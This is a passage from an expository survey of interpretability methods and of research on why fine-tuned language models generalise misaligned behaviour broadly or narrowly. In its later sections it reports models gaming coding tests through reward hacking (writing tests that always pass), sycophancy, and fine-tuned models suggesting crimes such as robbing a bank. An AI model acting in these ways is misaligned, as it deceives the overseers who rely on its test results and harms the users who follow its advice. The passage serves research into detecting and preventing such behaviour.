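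These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. The neuron that outputs 0, 1 or 2 adds its inputs, and "OR" and "AND" are both coarse descriptions of that. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stricter standard might help, which would require an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. All these explanations also give the same answers on XOR's four possible inputs, so the study shows that the usual tests don't determine a network's mechanism but doesn't cast doubt on which rule the network follows.

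### A search that can fit almost any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about interchange interventions. When a network spreads a value over many neurons, these tests need an alignment map, which translates the network's activity into the variables of the proposed algorithm and back. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if we allow any reversible map, however complicated, we can fit any algorithm for a task to any network, provided that:

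- the set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is;
- every layer keeps all the information about the input;
- in every layer, some pattern of activity would lead to each possible output;
- the network is large enough to match the steps of the algorithm in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, this works because the map itself can carry out the algorithm. If a layer keeps all the information about the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's intermediate value, and then generate activity that makes the network produce the desired output.

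The theorem also matters for the choice between NESTED and EQUAL-COUNT, because both are correct on strings like those in the training data and so both count as algorithms for the task. If its other conditions hold, some map will let an EQUAL-COUNT network pass every interchange test for NESTED that uses only such strings. Giving the network `)(` would still show that it answers True.

A map may exist and still be hard to find, so Sutter and colleagues also searched for maps. They used four sizes of Pythia and sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The two smallest models never learned this task. With flexible maps, the algorithm fitted models of every size perfectly even before training, so a perfect score from such a search is no evidence about what a network has learned. With linear maps, the fit in the largest model rose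 roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only after full training.

On a simpler task, one algorithm scored only about 50% with every kind of map, even the flexible ones. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps.

Allowing only linear maps keeps the test meaningful but may miss information that a network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences this way, but notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable starting point for language models, though they don't guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 fits by matching variables directly to groups of neurons, without searching for a complicated map.

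### Cosets or group representations?

A dispute about networks that multiply permutations shows how evidence can help decide between two detailed explanations. A permutation rearranges a set of objects, and multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other. The permutations of a set form a group, in which multiplying any two gives another and each has an inverse that undoes it. The networks had one hidden layer and learned to multiply the 120 permutations of five objects.

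In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued that such networks multiply matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same kind of network and concluded that it sorts permutations into sets called cosets. Both ideas can be explained using the permutations of just three objects.

An equilateral triangle has corners at positions 1 (right), 2 (top) and 3 (left). Six moves put it back onto itself: turning it by 0°, 120° or 240°, and flipping it about one of its three axes of symmetry. Together, these moves give all six permutations of the three corners.

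A group representation assigns a matrix to each move, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the moves. (This sense of "representation" is different from the patterns of activity inside a network.) For example, a turn through angle θ has the matrix with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). The trace of a matrix is the sum of the numbers on its main diagonal. It is 2 for the turn of 0°, −1 for the other two turns and 0 for each flip.

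According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network converts the two moves *a* and *b* into matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer *c* by

score(*c*) = trace of ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*)⁻¹

If *c* is correct, the last matrix undoes the other two, so the trace has its highest value, 2. The method for adding modulo 113 is a special case in which each frequency corresponds to a group representation made of rotations.

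Cosets come from asking where one corner goes. Two of the six moves leave the corner at position 1 in place, two take it to position 2, and two take it to position 3. The pair that leaves it in place is a subgroup, because combining those two moves never produces a move outside the pair. The three pairs are cosets of this subgroup. Stander and colleagues found that a typical neuron adds two numbers, each of which depends only on the coset of one of the moves. Here is how such a neuron could check whether the combined move takes a corner from position 1 to position 3:

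| First move takes the corner at 1 to | Number | Second move brings to 3 the corner at | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 3 | 2 |

The numbers cancel exactly when the first move takes the corner from 1 to the position from which the second move takes it to 3. If they don't cancel, the network can lower the score of every answer that takes the corner from 1 to 3. The neuron outputs zero when its total is negative, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect those cases. With similar neurons for the other pairs of positions, the network lowers the score of every answer except the correct one.

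The two methods are hard to tell apart from the network's answers. Suppose the correct answer is a turn of 240°, and the coset method scores each possible answer by how many corners it sends to the right place:

| Possible answer | Trace | Corners sent to the right place |
|---|---|---|
| Turn of 240° (correct) | 2 | 3 |
| Either of the other turns | −1 | 0 |
| Any flip | 0 | 1 |

The two scores always differ by exactly 1. The network's probabilities depend only on the differences between its scores, so both methods would give the same probabilities.

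One of Chughtai and colleagues' main pieces of evidence was that traces from two group representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores of their main five-object network. Stander and colleagues replied that counting shared cosets would produce the same correlation, which weakens that evidence. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of a group representation that records only whether a permutation is even or odd. They also examined 228 networks, some of which multiplied permutations of six objects. For more than 99% of the neurons, sorting permutations by coset explained at least some of the variation in the neuron's input, and usually nearly all of it.

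Stander and colleagues then intervened on the five-object networks. Reversing the sign of one of the two numbers that each neuron adds reduced accuracy to zero, as expected if the numbers have to cancel. Reversing both signs left accuracy at 100%. When they made the neurons treat negative totals as positive ones, the loss fell, which the matrix explanation does not predict.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both studies had missed. In the triangle example, the matrices move the corners among themselves, and a neuron can follow one corner by measuring its position along a fixed direction. The numbers in the coset table are such measurements. Apart from their scale, 2, 0 and −2 are the horizontal positions of the three corners. Each number comes from the matrix for the move, as Chughtai and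 colleagues' findings would suggest, and is the same for every move in a coset, as Stander and colleagues observed. With five objects, the triangle becomes five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also worked out that the network needs at least one neuron for every ordered pair of points, all using the same direction, so five points require at least 25 neurons. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learned one of two representations of the five-object group much more often than the other, even though both use 4 × 4 matrices. The neuron count explains this difference, because the less common representation needs at least ten points, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

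To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into compact proofs, the kind of proof Gross and colleagues had used to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network. They trained 100 new networks on permutations of five objects. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. The new explanation guaranteed 50.4% on average, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair of permutations. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Many of the networks where the explanation failed had a different structure, in which the neurons used different directions or some pairs of points had no neuron.

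Interventions were less decisive. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset explanation could not apply, and the effects were in the same direction. The 0% guarantee doesn't refute the coset explanation either, since even a correct explanation can get a low guarantee. The strongest evidence was that the new explanation accounted for both groups' observations and gave high guarantees for about half the networks.

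Later studies support the role of group representations. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that training almost always leads each neuron to specialise in a single group representation that cannot be split into smaller ones. The proof assumes that neurons square their input and that the network trains on the whole multiplication table. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, calculated from the multiplication table alone that a five-object network should end up using one of two 16-dimensional parts of a 120-dimensional space. When they restricted the network to such a part from the start, the median number of steps before it generalised fell from 64,050 to 150. Neither result settles how the neurons combine their information.

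Everyone in this dispute agreed on which rule the networks followed, because a computer can check all 14,400 pairs of permutations. When a task has too many possible inputs to check, we may be unsure of the rule as well.

### The best of a bad lot

The first two explanations of the permutation networks were both incomplete, so choosing the better one would not have given the full answer. Bas van Fraassen raised this problem about science in general in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). He argued that scientists can choose only among the theories someone has thought of, and the best of these may be the best of a bad lot. Before believing the best one, we need some reason to think that a true theory is among them.

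This is a serious problem for contrastive explanation, because van Fraassen's account of why-questions assumes that the topic, the claim to be explained, is true. "Why does this network follow NESTED rather than EQUAL-COUNT?" has no correct answer if the network follows FIRST-SYMBOL, the unlisted rule that Li and colleagues found in 18 networks.

Strong evidence for one listed rule over another doesn't show that the network follows the favoured rule. Suppose a network gives NESTED's answer to 70 of 100 separating strings and EQUAL-COUNT's answer to the other 30. If a network has an independent 5% chance of departing from its rule on each string, the likelihood ratio favours NESTED by 19⁴⁰ to 1, a number with 52 digits. But a network that followed NESTED would depart from it on 30 or more of the 100 strings only about once in a thousand trillion tests.

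One reply is to add FIRST-SYMBOL and any other rules we can think of to the list, but we cannot list every rule that fits the training data. Looking inside the network can suggest some that we would otherwise miss, as Gurnee and colleagues found with `@@`.

We can also look for behaviour that no listed rule predicts. A score of 70 out of 100 should make us doubt both NESTED and EQUAL-COUNT, even if we can't name a third rule. But this check can reveal such behaviour only on the inputs we try.

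A more modest response is to claim only that one rule fits better than another. "This network's answers are closer to NESTED than to EQUAL-COUNT" is true of the network that scored 70, whatever rule it follows. We can also explain why a network answered False to `)(` rather than True without knowing its rule. That explanation may be enough to find the parts of the network responsible for this answer, but not to predict other answers, because FIRST-SYMBOL, for example, agrees with NESTED about `)(` but disagrees about `())(`.

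### Choosing between explanations that pass

When several explanations pass every available test, we could accept them all. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network agree on every input, someone who only wants to know the network's rule can accept both without harm. But accepting both may discourage further research. Anyone content with both early explanations of the permutation networks would have had little reason to look for the structure behind them.

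Another option is to ask only that an explanation help us predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable if researchers are clear about their goals. This standard suits questions about rules, because rival rules differ only in the answers they predict. But explanations that have done equally well on the tests so far may differ on later ones. The two bracket programs with limits make the same predictions up to 40 brackets and different ones beyond that. Researchers who use this standard therefore need to keep looking for inputs or interventions on which the remaining explanations differ.

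Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, would choose by explanatory virtues, which are features that they believe make an explanation more likely to be true. They open with the dispute about permutation networks, as a case in which researchers had no systematic way to choose. One of their virtues is unification, the ability to connect observations that might otherwise seem unrelated. They measure how well an explanation *E* does this for the observations *x*₁ to *xₙ* by what they call co-explanation:

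log [ P(*x*₁, …, *xₙ* | *E*) / ( P(*x*₁ | *E*) × … × P(*xₙ* | *E*) ) ]

Suppose an explanation gives each of two observations a probability of ½ but implies that they always occur together. The probability of both is then ½, instead of the ¼ it would be if they were independent, and the formula gives log 2, or one bit. Wu and colleagues' explanation has this virtue, because a neuron that follows one corner must show both the pattern Chughtai and colleagues found and the one Stander and colleagues found.

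Another virtue of an explanation is being hard to vary, which means that small changes make it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure this by the logarithm of the explanation's accuracy minus its complexity. The version of NESTED that answers False to anything over 40 brackets is more complex than plain NESTED but no more accurate on shorter strings, so this standard favours plain NESTED.

That is a good reason to try NESTED first, but not a reason to skip the longer strings. The network never had to handle a 41st bracket in training, so it may fail there no matter how simple NESTED is to state. Van Fraassen thought simplicity gives us a reason to use a theory rather than to believe it, and that seems right here.

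Simplicity is also hard to apply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that we could measure it by the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and that these measures may rank explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that we should reject an explanation just because it uses one more neuron than another.

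Compact proofs avoid part of this difficulty because proof length is a definite measure of simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate the method highly, though Jaburi also worked on Wu and colleagues' study. The method helped to rank the explanations of the permutation networks, but only after Wu and colleagues had found a better explanation by examining the weights.

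## Why fine-tuned language models generalise broadly or narrowly

Nobody can run a language model on every possible input, and fine-tuning covers only a small part of what people will later ask it. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on questions about car maintenance, all with harmful answers. At least two rules fit these data:

- NARROW: give harmful answers about cars, and answer everything else as before.
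- BROAD: give harmful answers about everything.

Any question on another subject is a separating input. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) put such questions to GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. When a user needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas, the original model suggests freelance work, while the model trained on bad car advice suggests robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

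Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a model learns something closer to BROAD than to NARROW. Most of the studies are recent preprints, and some trained only one model per setting.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered an effect they called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to unrelated questions. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*), so the code alone does not explain why the misalignment spread beyond coding.

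The affected models follow BROAD only some of the time. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6% on 48 questions they had fixed beforehand. Like that of the BERT models that relied on word overlap to different degrees, their behaviour falls between two simple rules.

Wang and colleagues produced the effect with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and mathematics. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. They also produced it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training strengthens those that earn a high score. A score contains much less information than a written answer, so they suspect the model already had a representation of the broader behaviour.

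BROAD also covers several rules. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight openly available models, using 13 fine-tuning data sets. Models with similar overall rates of misaligned behaviour could behave badly in very different ways. Wang and colleagues noticed a similar difference in GPT-4o, which was more likely to mention a desire for control or violations of privacy after training on insecure code, and more likely to give users harmful advice after training on bad advice. An explanation of the overall rate may therefore not explain any of the particular behaviours.

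### When the data set is the cause

Some apparent discoveries about how models generalise depend on accidental features of the training data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available 14-billion-parameter model, on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples undid most of the misalignment from the first round, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back, so the safe advice seemed to have made the model resistant to becoming misaligned again.

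But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model a second time. Their original comparison had changed both safety and length, so it could not show that safety caused the recovery. They studied only one model, but their result is a good reason to match answer lengths in any experiment of this kind.

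The effect of presenting insecure code as teaching material may also depend on the model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the difference that Betley and colleagues had found was missing or even reversed. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the same code presented as teaching material.

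The form of the text may also affect how broadly a model generalises. For *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) collected web documents about villains, domination and harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content clearly changed behaviour. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the question-and-answer form or the machine-generated wording was responsible.

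In the workshop paper *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that the form matters. They fine-tuned models on chemistry questions and human-written answers from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, which suggests that machine-generated wording is not necessary. However, the most upvoted answers also caused some, so part of the effect may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the bad advice.

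### Characters in the pretraining data

Pretraining exposes a model to many kinds of speaker, including criminals, internet trolls and sarcastic advisers. Wang and colleagues suspected that bad advice strengthens the representation of such characters. To look for them, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the model's activity **h** as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

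**h** ≈ **b** + Σ *aᵢ* **d**ᵢ

Here **b** is a constant, each **d**ᵢ is a direction that the autoencoder learned, and *aᵢ* is the strength of that direction on the current input. Nearly all the strengths are zero on any given input. Researchers call the directions features and try to work out what each one represents from the texts that activate it.

Wang and colleagues had 2.1 million features from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They narrowed them down as follows:

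1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that might reveal misalignment, and measured the average strength of each feature.
2. They kept 1,000 of the features that had increased most.
3. They added each of these directions to the original model's activity, to see whether its answers became misaligned. This is called steering.
4. They took the ten features with the strongest effect, subtracted them from misaligned models to see whether their answers improved, and examined the texts that activated each feature most.

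The most effective feature was named the "toxic persona" feature because it responded to toxic speech, usually by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models better behaved. The change in its strength perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Reasoning models that OpenAI had rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

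The proposed explanation is that strengthening a bad character makes the bad answers in the training data more probable, which lowers the loss. Pretraining has already connected that character with many other kinds of behaviour, so the model's answers also change on subjects the fine-tuning data didn't cover.

This explains quite well why a misaligned model differs from the original GPT-4o, or from a model trained on correct advice, but it explains less well why the model learned BROAD rather than NARROW. All the models trained entirely on bad advice became broadly misaligned to some degree, so Wang and colleagues had no narrow model for comparison. A narrow model might also use the toxic persona feature, but only for questions about cars.

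Steering also shows only what a feature can do. In Vetter and colleagues' study of four openly available models, steering with one feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, while fine-tuning never produced more than 35%. They chose candidate features partly by reading descriptions of them, and about 20% of these caused misalignment. Features chosen at random from the same lists almost never did, so steering in general was not the cause.

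However, the features that increased most during fine-tuning were not the best for steering. Some of the features that caused misalignment most effectively also failed to remove it when subtracted from fine-tuned models. A feature may therefore produce misaligned answers when used for steering without being responsible for them in a fine-tuned model. Subtracting the feature from the fine-tuned model is a better test of whether it is responsible, but does not show why training strengthened it.

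The toxic persona feature may be more useful as an early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on good and bad examples mixed in different proportions. With only 5% bad data, the feature was noticeably stronger, although the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. But the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for, and fine-tuning was short. They warn that detecting an unknown problem after longer training could be much harder.

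### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

If a bad character helps a model learn BROAD, preventing the model from using that character during fine-tuning should change what it learns. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced a method of this kind, concept ablation fine-tuning. Throughout fine-tuning, it removes several directions from the network's activity that together represent an unwanted concept, extending the training test that removes only one.

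Nadaf's experiment used the same operation on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the directions, he had the original model process each answer twice, each time with a different system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation). One prompt described the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other described the same speaker as cautious. The answer's wording was identical both times, so the difference in the model's activity had to come from the description. Directions found with answers on four unrelated subjects overlapped with one another far more than random directions would.

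| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Same number of random directions removed | 27.5% |
| Persona directions added to the original model, strongest usable setting | 45.4% |

Removing the directions only after ordinary fine-tuning reduced misalignment by about a third. The directions seem to matter more during training than when the model produces its answers, a difference that tests on the finished model alone would not have shown.

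The treated model did not learn NARROW either. A model given ordinary fine-tuning gave the intended bad advice on its training subject about 90% of the time. Removing the directions reduced this to zero. The experiment therefore helps explain why the model learned to give bad advice at all, but not why the bad advice spread beyond one subject. Nadaf acknowledges this limitation and suggests that being a reckless adviser on one subject may depend on the same character.

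The control is also incomplete because Nadaf matched the random directions to the persona directions in number but did not check that they carried as much of the model's activity. Removing directions that the model uses heavily could disrupt training for reasons unrelated to the persona, although fine-tuning on harmless data still worked. The study has one author and covers one model, but Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt also reduced misalignment by removing persona directions in models of two other sizes. When they instead steered a model away from the persona during training, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They ran each treatment only once, but the result suggests that training can compensate for a constant push in one direction.

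Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared BROAD with NARROW and found BROAD much easier to reach, using measures of efficiency and stability. This resembles the explanation of why networks learn to add instead of memorising. NARROW requires the model to change its answers on one subject while leaving its answers on every other subject unchanged, which may be harder than changing them everywhere.

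Zhang and colleagues looked for training runs that ended with a narrower rule. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the training steps changed over time. No run produced a model that fit the training data equally well but behaved clearly better on other subjects. This is consistent with a strong preference for the broad rule, but they varied only one part of training, with one model and one data set.

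### When a lesson stays in its context

It is easier to explain why a lesson spreads if we also have models in which it did not. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, obtained both kinds by varying the system prompt during fine-tuning. They taught four behaviours to Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

- mentioning goblins;
- reasoning more briefly;
- sycophancy, or agreeing with users too readily;
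- reward hacking, or exploiting the tests of a coding task without solving it.

One study trained a separate model for each combination of behaviour, base model and system prompt, using 15 system prompts and producing 120 models in total. The rival rules differ in which system prompts trigger the behaviour, not in which question subjects do. For example, a model might learn to mention goblins only under the system prompt it was trained with, or under every system prompt.

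Zhao and colleagues measured the difference by

narrowness = (rate under the training prompt) − (average rate under other prompts)

leaving out prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour. One Qwen model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. Its narrowness was therefore 16.6 percentage points. A low value can mean that a behaviour spread widely, but it can also mean that the model never learned the behaviour well, so both rates matter.

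One explanation is that a model has a default persona, its usual manner when it has no special instructions, which influences its answers under every prompt. If the training prompt produces a persona close to the default, fine-tuning should change this shared part of the model, and the trained behaviour should spread to other prompts. If the training prompt produces a very different persona, the change should be more confined to similar prompts.

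To measure how close a prompt is to the default, they ran the model on 10,000 pieces of web text before fine-tuning. For each prompt *s*, they averaged the activity at the last input token to get a vector **μ**(*s*), and calculated

distance(*s*) = 1 − cos(**μ**(*s*), **μ**(default))

averaged over several layers. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so a prompt with the same effect as the default has a distance of zero.

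Behaviour learned under more distant prompts spread less. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Since Zhao and colleagues measured distance before fine-tuning, they could in principle use it to choose a prompt that limits how far a behaviour spreads. They claim only that distance predicts which prompts will give narrower results, not exactly how far a behaviour will spread.

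The correlation does not show that personas are responsible. A prompt might change a model's activity for many reasons, and the average vector reflects all of them. Perhaps a distant prompt is easier for the model to distinguish from other prompts, which would make it easier for the model to learn a rule that applies only under that prompt.

Zhao and colleagues then looked for the parts of the input that supported the behaviour. They replaced a fine-tuned model's activity at one layer with the original model's activity on the same text, either at the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn, or at the marker that opens the model's answer, which is the same under every prompt. For goblins and reward hacking, replacing the activity at the prompt removed more of a narrow behaviour, and replacing it at the answer marker removed more of a broad one.

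This fits the proposed division between local and shared personas. But any model that shows a behaviour only under one prompt needs information about that prompt, whether or not it has a default persona. A stronger test is to change the distance and then fine-tune again.

### Changing how far a behaviour spreads

Zhao and colleagues took a "playful mentor" prompt and trained the model to answer under it as it normally would with no system prompt. This training used ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the four behaviours. They then taught the model a behaviour under the playful prompt and measured its narrowness:

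| Training before the lesson | Distance | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful prompt matched to the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful prompt matched to an "angel" prompt | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Playful prompt matched to a "competitor" prompt | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Two unrelated prompts matched to each other | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

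Matching the playful prompt to the default made all three behaviours spread more, and the same happened with the other two training prompts. In the control (last row), the extra training left the distance almost unchanged and did not make goblins or reward hacking spread more, so extra training alone probably does not explain those results. But narrowness for sycophancy fell from 26.0 to 16.9 in the control, so some of the change in sycophancy must have a cause other than distance. Distance does not explain every difference between the other rows either. Goblins spread more after matching to the competitor prompt than to the angel prompt, although matching to the angel prompt brought the playful prompt closer to the default.

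In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first taught the model one behaviour without a system prompt and then a second behaviour under a different prompt. Teaching the model to mention goblins before teaching it sycophancy reduced the narrowness of the sycophancy from 20.7 to 7.4. When both stages taught the model to mention goblins, narrowness fell much further, from 63.5 to 4.8, but this result is less informative because the first stage could already have made the model mention goblins under many prompts.

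They also tried to keep a behaviour narrow by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = (error on the lesson) + (change in answers under the default prompt)

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It compares the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to possible answers. The next table shows its effect on Qwen3-4B when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant":

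| Behaviour | Penalty | Rate under training prompt | Average rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | No | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Goblins | Yes | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Reward hacking | No | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Reward hacking | Yes | 74.2% | 10.7% |

Unlike Nadaf's treated model, these models kept the behaviour in the context where they had learned it. They are the clearest examples in these studies of an intervention producing a narrow rule instead of a broad one.

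The penalty favours the narrower of the two rules, because a model that mentioned goblins under every prompt would have to change its answers under the default prompt. It is therefore unsurprising that the behaviour was rare under that prompt. The evidence for the persona hierarchy is that the behaviour also became rare under prompts to which the penalty never applied. The penalty seems to have affected those prompts too, as we would expect if they share a default persona with the default prompt.

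The penalty had a different effect in reinforcement learning. Without it, Qwen3-4B learned to cheat on coding problems by writing a test function that always passed, and did so 42% to 55% of the time under four prompts. With the penalty, the model cheated at most 0.2% of the time and kept most of its improvement in accuracy. The rate was this low even under the training prompt, so the model did not learn a narrow form of cheating. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made cheating too rare during training for the model to discover it and for reinforcement learning to strengthen it.

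### Forecasting which traits will change

A good explanation should help us predict what a model will learn from training data nobody has tried. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested predictions for 24 traits, including honesty, narcissism, caring about users and willingness to help with harmful requests. They used Qwen3.5-9B, its pretrained-only version, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

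They tried to strengthen one trait at a time and measured how the other 23 changed, which they call spillover. Some of it was hard to anticipate. After fine-tuning on cooperative answers, for example, all three models became more willing to comply with harmful requests. They compared several ways to predict the spillover from fine-tuning on 50 example answers:

| Basis for the forecast | Rank correlation with actual spillover |
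|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt that asks the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Average change when training targets other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | about 0.24 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecast ranked all the changes correctly, and 0 would mean that it was no help. The best forecast came from running the same experiment on other models. This is useful to a developer who can test a data set on a small model first, but it does not explain why either model changes.

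Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, could read the descriptions and test questions for each trait but not the results. Hunter and colleagues told it to base some of its forecasts on theories, such as a preference for simple features or the correlations between human traits. None of the theories was specific enough to make its forecasts noticeably better than those it made using its own judgement. The theories could still be true, since Claude may have applied them badly.

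The forecast based on the average change uses no information about the trait that training is meant to strengthen, yet it does as well as the system prompt because some traits tend to change in the same direction whatever the model is taught. Hunter and colleagues call this drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift closely matched the difference between the model and its pretrained version, with a correlation of 0.88, so fine-tuning on almost anything may partly undo the later training that made the model a helpful assistant.

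Drift is therefore a rival explanation for some broad changes. If a model becomes less careful after training on bad medical advice, we need to know whether training on harmless data would have had the same effect. Wang and colleagues trained models on correct advice, which are a good control. These models behaved well, so drift alone does not explain emergent misalignment in GPT-4o.

Hunter and colleagues think their results give some support to the idea that training selects among human-like characters. But even when supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning targeted the same trait, their effects on the other traits differed noticeably, with a correlation of only 0.42. The target character alone cannot explain that difference. The researchers trained one model for each combination of trait, method and base model, so some of the variation may come from the random seed. Another language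 model scored all the answers.

### Predictions from a model's representations

Descriptions of traits may be a poor basis for predicting how fine-tuning generalises, because traits that sound unrelated can have similar representations inside a model. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested this with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its models. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, and measured how the models' support for the others changed.

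Their measure allows for the room a model has to change. Suppose it acts on a value with an average score of *a* before training and *a*′ afterwards, where both lie between 0 and 1. Then

*G* = (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the score rises, and (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it falls

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap and gives 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

One study tested whether a base model's activations could predict how much training on one value would affect another. For each value, it calculated the average difference in activations between answers that supported the value and answers that opposed it, then based its predictions on the similarity between two values' difference vectors. Predictions from the best activation-based methods had a correlation of 0.45 with the actual effects, compared with 0.05 for predictions based on the similarity between the values'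 written descriptions. Comparing the text of the example answers worked better than comparing descriptions, but not as well as using activations.

This is good evidence that a model's internal representations contain useful information about how it will generalise. But 0.45 is well below Liu and colleagues' estimate of 0.89 for the best possible forecast of this type. Such a forecast cannot be perfect because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty. Liu and colleagues also did not change the similarity between two values and then retrain the model, so they have not shown that the similarity causes the spillover.

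Zhang and colleagues similarly used a model's representations from before fine-tuning. They used the activity that each test question produced to predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it, and explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) asks whether the spread would look surprising if we judged similarity by the original model's representations. The paper also criticises explanations that depend on complicated manipulations of a model's internal activity. If the model already represents two subjects similarly, BROAD may require a smaller extension of the training data than it seems to us. That would help explain which subjects are affected, but we would still need to know why their similarities affect the model's behaviour more than their differences do.

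### A shared line for familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Training that makes a bad behaviour more common on the subject it covers usually makes that behaviour more common on other subjects too. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models from several families to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic. They varied the learning rate, amount of data, weight decay and other settings, and found that the relationship is regular.

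For a given pair of subjects, let *p*in be the rate of the behaviour on the training subject and *p*out the rate on the other subject. They found that

Φ⁻¹(*p*out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*in)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. The constants α and β are the height and slope of the line. When training could change every layer, much the same line often fitted models of different families and sizes.

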